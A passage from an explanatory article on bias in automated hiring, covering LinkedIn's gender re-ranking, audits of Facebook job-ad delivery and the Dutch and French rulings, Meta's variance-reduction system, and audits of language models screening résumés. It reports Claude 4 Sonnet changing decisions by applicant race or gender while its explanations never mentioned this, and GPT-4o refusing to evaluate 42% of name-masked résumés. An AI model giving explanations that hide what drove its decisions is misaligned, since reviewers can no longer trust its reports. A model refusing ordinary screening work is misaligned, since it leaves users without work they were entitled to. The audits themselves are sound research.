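| 9 | 3 | 5 | Man | 0.84 | 6 |
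| 10 | 4 | 6 | Woman | 0.73 | 12 |

At place 3, 40% of three is 1.2, so the list needs at least one woman, and the highest-scoring woman moves up from ninth. The minimum rises by one at places 5, 8 and 10, and each time the next highest-scoring woman moves up. At the other places, the list already meets the minimum, so the remaining candidate with the highest score comes next. The men stay in their original order, as do the women, but two men drop out of the first ten.

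The woman in third place has a score of 0.79, and the man below her has 0.90. The rule has corrected an error if he scored higher only because men answer more messages, but it has overridden a good prediction if he really was the better match. It cannot distinguish the two cases, and because it moves people up or down by gender, it may not be lawful. It also doesn't correct the recruiter's criteria. LinkedIn treats everyone who meets those criteria as qualified, so a criterion that excludes many women lowers the share of places the rule reserves for women.

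### What testing showed

LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, a random half of whom saw re-ranked lists. Each gender met its minimum at every place in 33% of searches without re-ranking and 95% with it. The company also compared each gender's share of the first 100 places with its share of the matching candidates. On average, the gender that did worse in a search had about 77% of its expected share without re-ranking and about 99% with it. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many. LinkedIn then extended the rule to all users of its recruiting product.

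These figures show that the rule works as LinkedIn designed it, without measurable harm to recruiters. They are poor evidence that the original ranking was biased against women, because they describe whichever gender did worse in each search, which might have been men. The minimum is also so strict that unbiased lists often miss it. When half the candidates are women, each successive pair of places must contain one woman and one man, and filling ten places by coin toss would have only a 1 in 32 chance of achieving that. Geyik and colleagues also reported only the total number of messages, not whether more of them went to women.

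*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) examined LinkedIn's recruiter search between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers used a cheaper version of the product and inferred gender from first names. In nearly every search they analysed for this comparison, women had a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the whole list. The difference had almost vanished by about place 75. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 or 50 places.

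Some shortfall at the top would occur even if LinkedIn still followed the published rule, because the rule rounds the minimum down. In the example, women are 40% of the candidates but get none of the first two places and one of the first four. The shortfall is always less than one person, so it matters near the top of the list and hardly at all by place 100. But rounding cannot explain everything the team found. In 12 searches with almost complete data, the imbalance over the first 100 places was significantly larger than the one LinkedIn had reported with re-ranking. Mistaken guesses about gender may explain part of the difference.

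Behzad and colleagues infer from the narrowing gap that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its lists by gender. This is weak evidence, because women's share of the places must equal their share of the whole list by the time the list ends, and some lists had fewer than 200 names. LinkedIn's checks against fake accounts stopped the team from running a paired audit, so their results show a difference between groups but not its cause.

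### A LinkedIn model that underrated men

Another LinkedIn study used a different idea of fairness and reached a nearly opposite result. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) examined a retired model that decided which members to alert to a new vacancy. The model predicted whether a member would apply and whether the recruiter would then give the application attention. The study tested whether the scores were equally accurate for men and women, a property known as calibration. Men did better than women with similar scores, so the model had underrated the men.

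Correcting the scores would have sent 17% more alerts to men and 22% fewer to women. This is compatible with Jersin's account, because a model can give men higher scores than women on average and still underestimate how much more often men respond. The alert model was also separate from recruiter search, and LinkedIn never used this version widely.

The correction makes the score a better prediction of what people will do, including anything they do out of prejudice or lack of confidence. If recruiters ignore applications from women, an accurate model will send women fewer alerts. Yu and Saint-Jacques accept this. They count only a model's errors in predicting its target as algorithmic bias. They classify recruiters' prejudice and women's reluctance to apply as human bias and propose other remedies for it, such as telling applicants how they compare with the competition. They do not address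 whether the target is fair. Re-ranking, by contrast, reduces the effect of differences in response between men and women, whether or not the model predicted them accurately.

### Recruiters with and without a recommender

Kaya and Bogers report that the training data for Jobindex's recommender also came from candidates' positive or negative responses when recruiters contacted them about a job. Their study of 58,765 jobs compares recruiters who consulted the recommended list with those who skipped it. For the recruiters who consulted the list, it also distinguishes between candidates they chose from it and candidates they found afterwards in their own searches.

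| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance of being chosen, relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list, all their choices | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, choosing from the list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, searching for themselves afterwards | 0.88 |

The recommender never contacted anyone, so the first row shows what would have happened if Jobindex had written to the top names on each list without a recruiter's involvement. Recruiters who chose from the list reduced the imbalance, and their own searches afterwards reduced it further. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the recommender together are "more than the sum" of their parts, and that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches.

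Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation. Recruiters often decided whether to consult the list based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The recommender's top choices had a ratio of 0.71 for jobs where recruiters consulted the list and 0.70 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. No recruiter influenced those choices, so the difference must come from the jobs or the candidates available for them. Proportionally, it is nearly as large as the difference between 0.85 and 0.81. Most of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters with the recommender may therefore come from the kinds of job for which recruiters consulted the list.

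Kaya and Bogers also compared women and men within each of 87 job categories, and recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in 85% of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women. Women were therefore probably not contacted less only because employers were advertising jobs in male occupations. However, these figures are for the candidates whom recruiters contacted, so they do not establish whether the recommender itself ranked women lower within the same occupation.

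## Job advertisements on Facebook

A job board shows vacancies to people who are looking for work. An employer that advertises on Facebook can also reach people who are not looking, but Facebook decides who sees each advertisement. Several audits have found that it shows some jobs mostly to men and others mostly to women, even when the employer did not target by gender.

### How the auction picks an audience

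Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, divide Facebook advertising into two stages. In the first, the advertiser supplies the text and picture, chooses who may see the ad, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as getting the most clicks. For job, housing and credit ads in the US, Facebook no longer lets advertisers target people by age, gender or ZIP code. In the second stage, called delivery, Facebook holds an auction whenever it has space to show a user an ad.

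The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing ads:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Facebook's models calculate this rate and usually also set the bid, within the advertiser's budget. Like LinkedIn's scores, the rate measures how likely the user is to respond rather than their suitability for the job.

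An invented example shows two ways an advertisement can reach a skewed audience even when the employer chooses a neutral one. The employer bids $1 per click, and the quality score is zero.

| Case | User | Predicted chance of a click | Value of the job ad | Value of the best rival ad | Job ad shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions differ | Man | 1.2% | 1.2 cents | 1.0 cent | Yes |
| Predictions differ | Woman | 0.8% | 0.8 cents | 1.0 cent | No |
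| Rival ads differ | Man | 1.2% | 1.2 cents | 1.0 cent | Yes |
| Rival ads differ | Woman | 1.2% | 1.2 cents | 1.3 cents | No |

In the first case, the model predicts that men will click somewhat more often than women, and the auction turns this modest difference into an all-male audience. In the second, the model predicts the same click rate for everyone, but other advertisers will pay more to reach women. In practice, the competing advertisers vary from user to user, so the skew is rarely total.

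### The cost of reaching women

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker proposed the second explanation in a 2019 study of ads for careers in science and technology. As Ali and colleagues recount, Facebook showed these ads to more men than women, although women who saw them were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that advertisers compete harder for women because women respond more, so a cheap campaign loses auctions for women more often than auctions for men. This could happen even if Facebook's model had not learned to associate science with men.

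Ali and colleagues tested the idea by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest, so budget alone can change who sees an ad. However, this fiftyfold increase in budget lowered the share of men by only about ten percentage points, and the same team found much larger differences between ads with equal budgets.

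### Different jobs, same audience

Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job to the same people at the same time, with the same budget. They ran five versions of each ad, four showing a Black or White man or woman and one showing no people. In the most extreme results, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% men and 72% White, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% women, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. All the ads faced the same competition for the same users, so the differences must have come from how Facebook treated the ads' content.

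The evidence is stronger for gender than for race because Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad, but does not report their race. The researchers built their audience from North Carolina voter records, taking White voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another, so that a viewer's region indicated their race. If people around Charlotte were more interested in driving taxis than people around Raleigh, the results would look like a racial difference. The researchers ran each housing ad again with the regions swapped, and the Black share of the audience still ranged from 51% to 72%, which ruled out this explanation for the housing ads. They did not repeat the job ads with the regions swapped.

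In other experiments, the researchers examined how Facebook's model reaches its predictions. An ad about bodybuilding went mostly to men and one about cosmetics mostly to women from the first minutes, before many people could have reacted. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

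Researchers made ad pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square while the image data stayed in the file. Among all US users, ads with invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects still reached an audience that was about 58% men, compared with 44% for stereotypically female subjects. Viewers could not have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested.

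Unlike Zhang and Kuhn's audit of Chinese job boards, which varied the person, these tests varied the ad. They show that Facebook's predictions for different ads diverge along gender lines, but they cannot show whether the model uses gender itself or a person's interests and past clicks, which can act as proxies for gender.

### Pairing jobs with similar requirements

Facebook could defend a skewed audience by arguing that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tests this defence by comparing ads from pairs of employers that were hiring for much the same work but employed different proportions of women. If qualifications explained the skew, both ads in a pair should reach about the same mix of men and women. The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on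 LinkedIn, with a different audience each time. The last two columns show the number of trials in which the mix differed significantly between the two ads.

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women | Facebook | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half are women) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
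| Sales associate | Leith, a car dealer (17.9% are women across the trade) | Reeds, a jeweller (62% are women across the trade) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

In all nine Facebook trials, the employer with more women on its staff, or in its trade, also had more women in its audience. Only one LinkedIn result was significant, and only barely. Imana and colleagues describe it as running opposite to the direction they expected.

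The LinkedIn tests were less sensitive, though. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from the county, and in the trials with a published breakdown, between 31% and 44% of showings had no usable county. In one of those trials, women accounted for 49% of the Domino's showings and 54% of the Instacart showings for which gender could be inferred. That gap is in the same direction as the gender difference between the two workforces, but with fewer than 500 usable showings per ad, it could easily be chance. LinkedIn's ads are therefore probably much less skewed than Facebook's, but a gap of a few percentage points remains possible. The tests also covered only LinkedIn's advertising, not its recruiter search, which it re-ranks by gender.

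All of these ads were set to reach people likely to apply. The employer might then be responsible for a skew, since it chose that objective and men and women may respond differently. Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook tests with the ads set to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three trials for every job, so the employer's choice of objective explains only part of the skew.

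The pairs control for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an ad for delivering groceries rather than one for delivering pizza, perhaps because they know other women who deliver groceries. Facebook's prediction would then be accurate, and the dispute would be over whether an accurate prediction of behaviour is a fair basis for deciding who hears of a job, as Yu and Saint-Jacques asked about LinkedIn's job alerts.

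### Global Witness's tests

Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, ran simpler tests with real vacancies. In the UK, Facebook showed an ad for mechanics to an audience that was 96% men and an ad for nursery nurses to one that was 95% women. The audience was 75% men for pilots and 77% women for psychologists. Facebook told City A.M. (*Facebook accused of gender discrimination in job adverts*) that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most.

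Global Witness later reported similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by the US television station KVIA. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives combined figures from the 2022 and 2023 tests of 90.9% for jobs stereotypically held by men and 78.6% for jobs stereotypically held by women.

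The combined figures most likely mean that 90.9% of the people who saw the ads for stereotypically male jobs were men, and 78.6% of those who saw the ads for stereotypically female jobs were women, since Global Witness's UK figures count people. MediaLaws describes them as percentages of ads "being seen by" men or women, which cannot be literally right because many people of both sexes see each ad. The figures pool several countries and occupations, and they do not mean that 90.9% of men saw an ad for a stereotypically male job.

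Unlike Imana and colleagues, Global Witness did not control for qualifications. Even so, its results are hard to attribute to ad prices. If job ads reached fewer women because women cost more to reach, ads for preschool teachers should also have reached too few women, but they reached mostly women.

### The Dutch and French decisions

Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights organisation, Bureau Clara Wichmann, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled against Meta, Facebook's parent company, on 18 February 2025. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented them, summarises the reasoning:

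1. Showing job ads to users is a service, so Dutch equal-treatment law applies to it.
2. Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, meaning a seemingly neutral practice that puts one gender at a disadvantage.
3. Meta then had to disprove the presumption, and failed.
4. An advertising algorithm can promote stereotypes if nobody monitors it, so Meta has a duty to check how far this happens and to neutralise it. It had not shown that it did so.

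The second and third steps matter most for evidence. Outsiders cannot inspect Facebook's model, but under this reasoning they only need to show a skewed outcome that requires an explanation.

No audit had established whether the algorithm uses data on gender. Meta acknowledged to the Institute that it can, MediaLaws reports. In October 2026, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı published *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann. According to Bannor, Meta said at the hearing that the algorithm draws on age, interests, location and gender. The Institute found no age discrimination, although Facebook had shown some ads more often to certain age groups in the tests. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

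France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, in a case brought by Global Witness and two French women's groups. It decided that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination. Under the usual distinction, treating people differently because of gender sounds like direct discrimination, or disparate treatment in US terms. But both bodies were judging a system built to predict interest in any kind of ad, not a rule written to keep women away from particular jobs.

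Meta rejected the French decision the following month, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports. In an earlier statement quoted by MediaLaws, the company said that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender. That does not address the audits described here, which all found skew even when the advertiser had chosen a neutral audience. The French watchdog gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Nine months after that deadline, Anadolu Ajansı mentioned it but did not report any change to the algorithm or any penalty.

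### Meta's variance reduction system

Meta already had a system that did roughly what the Dutch Institute described, measuring an ad's skew and counteracting it, but had built it for housing ads in the US. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement on 27 June. The department alleged both disparate treatment, because the delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, and disparate impact. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build the system, which it calls the Variance Reduction System. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

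The system compares two proportions. The first is each group's share of everything Facebook showed, over the previous 30 days, to the people the advertiser had targeted. The second is the group's share of the showings of this particular ad. For gender, the variance is

½ × (|men's first share − men's second share| + |women's first share − women's second share|).

Suppose men and women each receive half of all ads recently shown to the people an ad targets, but men receive 70% of that ad's showings. The variance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the ad's showings would have to move from men to women to match the benchmark. The calculation for race uses four groups. Most users tell Meta their gender, but Meta estimates race from surname and ZIP code.

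When the variance is too high, the system multiplies the bid without changing the predicted response. In the first case of the worked example, raising the bid for women from $1 to $1.30 would make the ad worth 1.04 cents, enough to beat the rival ad.

The part of the system that decides whether to raise or lower a bid does not receive the user's gender or race. It receives a list of numbers summarising the user, along with the latest measurement of the variance, and predicts which bid change will reduce the variance. This can only work if the list contains information about gender and race, so the correction relies on proxies, as a biased model can.

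The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (January 2023) required that, by the end of that year, the variance be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and for 81.0% by estimated race. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

### Outside evaluation

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues first point out how Meta could meet these targets without helping anyone. The variance is based on the number of times an ad is shown rather than the number of people who see it, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would look perfectly balanced by gender. Small and large ads also count equally towards the targets, and 19% of ads can miss the target for race. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta exploits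 either weakness. But if it did, the official reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, could not easily detect it, because Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies and runs no ads of its own.

The researchers ran their own test, placing each ad twice, once labelled as housing, which turns the system on, and once without the label. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and university courses, and compared 36 pairs. By race, the variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs with the system off and in none with it on. By gender, it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs with the system off, so there was little to correct.

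These results make Meta look slightly better than it should. The team had no access to the true benchmark and estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, so those ads were bound to be fairly close to that estimate. Still, the system brought ads with very different natural audiences much closer together.

Turning the system on also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each of them by 12%. For the hair product, which normally went mostly to Black women, both groups being compared lost viewers in four of the six pairs, which researchers call levelling down. In the worked example, Meta could also have closed the gap by cutting the bid for men to 80 cents. The ad would then be worth 0.96 cents and lose every auction, so neither men nor women would see it.

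Dividing the budget between groups can avoid this loss. Imana and colleagues also split $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. For the same money, this generally reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did. Employers could not do this themselves because Facebook does not let them target job ads by gender, but Meta could divide the budget for them.

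The findings are less encouraging for job ads. The team labelled the hair-product ad as an employment ad and ran it with three audiences. Black users made up 55% to 60% of viewers when the ad had an employment or credit label, about 43% when it had a housing label, and 60% to 65% when it had no label. The variance stayed above 10%. Meta has no legal obligation to meet the housing targets for job ads, and it seems to apply a weaker version of the correction to them. The test used only one ad, which was not for a real job, and measured only race, so it remains unclear how far the system narrows the gender gap in job ads.

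## Language models that rank job applicants

Employers can use a language model to rank job applicants. A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of general text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Unlike Amazon's résumé-scoring tool, it doesn't need the employer's past résumés. Many language models still rate otherwise identical applicants differently when a name or label changes their apparent gender or race, but the group that benefits varies between audits.

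### Embeddings and prompts

One method of screening compares texts numerically. The model turns the job description and each résumé into an embedding, here a single list of numbers for the whole text. After scaling each list so that its squares add up to 1, the software calculates the similarity between résumé *r* and job description *d*:

sim(r, d) = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ

Identical lists score 1, and the score falls as they diverge. The employer then reads only the résumés with the highest scores.

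In the other method, the employer gives the model a prompt containing the vacancy, a résumé and an instruction such as "answer yes or no" or "give a score from 1 to 10", and acts on the reply.

Neither method requires hiring records, but both can pick up associations with gender and race from general text. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", learning this pattern improves the model's predictions. Learning which words tend to appear near a first name helps in the same way. A name at the top of a résumé can therefore change the embedding of the whole document, or the model's reply.

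Later training can strengthen or weaken these associations. Developers train embedding models further to give similar embeddings to texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. They train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, often to reduce prejudice. This stage, called post-training, may also overcorrect.

The effect of later training is hard to measure. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared the embeddings of men's and women's biographies within the same occupation. Training one model to imitate another lowered the average similarity between men's and women's biographies from 0.776 to 0.599, but this apparent widening of the gender gap was unstable, and sometimes reversed, once Yadav adjusted for how the model spreads out texts in general. An initial analysis had also treated up to 290 million overlapping pairs of biographies as independent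 evidence, which made a trivial difference of 0.0046 look highly statistically significant.

### Names and embeddings

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports a paired audit of three leading embedding models, using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Wilson and Caliskan added first names typical of Black women, Black men, White women or White men to each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. They then took the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description and tested whether each group was proportionally represented. They ran one test for race and one for gender for each model and occupation, making 27 of each.

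White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had the advantage in 51.9% of the gender tests and female names in 11.1%. Among men's names, White names had the advantage over Black names in all 27 tests.

However, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When they used equally rare White names instead, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The audit therefore doesn't establish that the models use race itself, because they may have responded to how common a name was in text. Black applicants could still be ranked lower in practice, since their names are rarer in text.

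The same two researchers later re-examined their data with two colleagues in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026). They point out that a figure like 85.1% measures how often a preference appeared but not how large it was, and that an average gap for a whole occupation hides the variation between jobs. They looked at individual screenings of Black and White men by one of the three models, selected the top 50 candidates in each, and divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher. The ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact; 55% of the screenings fell below that threshold, and 21% fell below 0.666.

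These percentages are weaker evidence of bias than they look. The ratio does not show which group did better, so some of the 55% may be cases that favoured Black men. The ratio can also fall below 0.8 by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 50 places went to a Black or a White man, it would do so about 48% of the time. The 48% is only a rough guide, because real places are not filled independently, but Wilson and colleagues do not estimate how often this would happen by chance.

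### Scores and interview decisions

Audits of prompted models more often find a small preference for women. An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications from 0 to 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men and White women 0.22 higher, but scored Black men 0.30 lower. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants would pass, these differences would raise a Black woman's chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

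These figures also show that a test of race alone can miss a difference between Black and White men. Black men score 0.30 points below White men, but if half the applicants of each race were women, Black applicants would average only 0.07 points below White applicants. Black applicants would average 0.04 points above White men, and White applicants 0.11 points above them.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They showed each model entry-level US vacancies and pairs of profiles that differed only in name, and asked whether to advance each applicant to a phone interview. To test for racial bias, they gave each model 24,024 pairs with one White and one Black applicant. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points ((953 − 443) / 24,024).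 It also favoured men by 1.9 points.

No later model significantly favoured White or male applicants. Nine of the other 13 favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and ten of the 12 others tested for gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. With so many pairs, this result is good evidence that any gap in that model is small with this prompt.

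Other studies have also found bias in favour of women. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. Its own audit used 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each tested with 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Four of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed a significant preference for women, but Llama 3.3 did not.

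*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), an Indian study, found much bigger gaps, mostly in favour of men. It used 332,044 job ads from a government portal and asked six open models to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for each job. The share of choices that went to the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Llama 3.1 was the most balanced, choosing the woman 41% of the time and declining to choose in 6% of cases. Because the two candidates differ only in gender, this design forces gender to decide the outcome. The same model might favour one gender far less in a real pool, where applicants also differ in skill and experience.

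### Salaries, job suggestions and descriptions

Models that favour women for interviews may still suggest paying them less. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 by having each choose one of eight names for a job. GPT-3.5 chose White women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. The researchers then gave the models gender-neutral biographies with different names attached and asked for a salary. In nearly every occupation with a significant gap, the models offered women less. The gaps averaged 0.7% for GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3.

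Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar gap with 2,484 résumés and five models, each tested as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions of the résumés got a higher average salary estimate than the female versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The male versions also used adjectives such as "decisive", while the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with four models and identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for three models acting as recruiters, but for only one acting as an expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap.

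An Italian experiment with GPT-5 found no significant gender difference in the jobs or industries the model suggested. For *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked the model three times about each of 24 invented profiles of graduates under 35. With so few profiles, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The model more often used words such as "empathetic" for women and "influential" for men. But each reply contained three adjectives, and counting each one separately makes the evidence for this difference look stronger than it is.

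### Why the direction changes

The same model can favour different groups in different tasks, as four tests of GPT-3.5 illustrate.

| Task | Study | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of eight names for a job | Nghiem and colleagues | White women |
| Score a résumé from 0 to 100 | VoxDev | Women, especially Black women |
| Decide whether to offer a phone interview | Gao and colleagues | White applicants and men |
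| Suggest a salary for a biography | Nghiem and colleagues | Men, in most occupations with a gap |

The tests also used different names and profiles, so the task may not explain every difference. But the table weakens Gao and colleagues' conclusion that bias reversed between the 2023 models and later ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo was their only model from 2023, and it had already favoured women when given another prompt. Their audit does show that later models behaved differently from GPT-3.5 Turbo when given the same prompt.

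Gao et al. and Gaebler et al. both suspect that post-training caused the preference for women and minorities, which would explain why the preference appears in models from several companies. But successive models also differ in size and training text, so comparing releases cannot isolate the effect of post-training. That would require testing the same model before and after post-training.

Adding realistic detail to a prompt can produce gaps between groups that a simpler test doesn't find. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With short prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in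 favour of Black and female applicants. The researchers suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the gaps remained about as large after they deleted those phrases.

The wording of a vacancy also affects how models score applicants. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models, which rated women lower for vacancies with words such as "competitive" than for those with words such as "supportive". The job titles also changed, for example from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so the comparison does not separate the effect of wording from that of occupation. In the race tests, the job titles stayed the same, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" sharply lowered the scores of non-White candidates. However, the prompts stated each candidate's race,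 which few résumés do.

If a model is given several candidates at once, their order can also affect its choice. A model that tends to pick the first candidate will seem to favour men if the man always comes first. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi therefore repeated their test with the order changed, and Nghiem and colleagues shuffled the names.

Names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a gap in results between two sets of names may partly reflect class. A model can also react to the presence of a name without treating men and women differently. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless version and found that one model rated a weak résumé lower when it had a man's or a woman's name, while another rated a strong résumé higher with either.

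### How closely the audits match employers' use

There is little public information about employers' use of language models. University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) gives an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies automate some part of hiring, but that figure includes much older kinds of software. Karvonen and Marks name LinkedIn and Indeed among the platforms that have deployed systems based on language models. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at the Japanese company Recruit, write that the main commercial use is matching candidates with vacancies, as job boards do, rather than screening applicants. They cite two works for this, from 2019 and 2020, both before the release of ChatGPT.

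Most screening products are closed to outsiders, so researchers test general-purpose models with their own prompts. Gao and colleagues mention the discrimination lawsuit against Workday, a vendor of screening software, but did not test its product. Their prompts gave only the employer, job title, location and date of each vacancy, and did not describe the work. Since small changes to a prompt can create or remove a gap between groups, an audit's result may not apply to an employer that uses the same model with different instructions.

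The gaps are still large enough to matter. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications to real employers, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Several models show gaps at least that large, though often in the opposite direction. Human review may not correct these gaps. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated models that had racial preferences, and followed the models' recommendations up to 90% of the time.

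### Instructions, name removal and equal selection rates

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore gender and race. This worked in Karvonen and Marks's short prompts but not in their realistic ones. Hoffstedde and colleagues added a detailed Japanese instruction to disregard the name and judge only skills and experience, but it made no meaningful difference overall. The preference for women shrank somewhat in GPT-4o but grew in Llama 3.3.

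Removing the names eliminated almost the entire gender gap in the Japanese audit. This is to be expected when two résumés differ only in the name, so it does not show that removing names works on real résumés. The software replaced each name with a marker for a private person, which unexpectedly caused GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi instead adjusted the cut-off for each model's estimated probability of choosing the woman, so that the model recommended women for half of all the vacancies. The models still steered men and women towards different jobs. Depending on the model, 21% to 38% of the women's recommendations would have had to move to other occupations to match the distribution of the men's. The vacancies for which Ministral chose women advertised pay about 57% lower than those for which it chose men. For Llama 3.1, the difference was about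 9%, while Llama 3 chose women for better-paid jobs on average.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering does not reliably prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks found that doing so removed the racial gap in one set of prompts, but the gap returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. None of its written explanations mentioned race or gender. A reviewer reading the explanations would miss bias that a paired audit detects by comparing the decisions.

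### Editing the model's internal values

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's calculations. While processing text, a model computes long lists of internal values, and a particular pattern in them often corresponds to a concept such as gender. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model invented descriptions of people who differ in race or gender, and average its internal values for each group.
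2. Subtract one group's average from the other's and scale the result, which gives a direction *u* that separates the groups.
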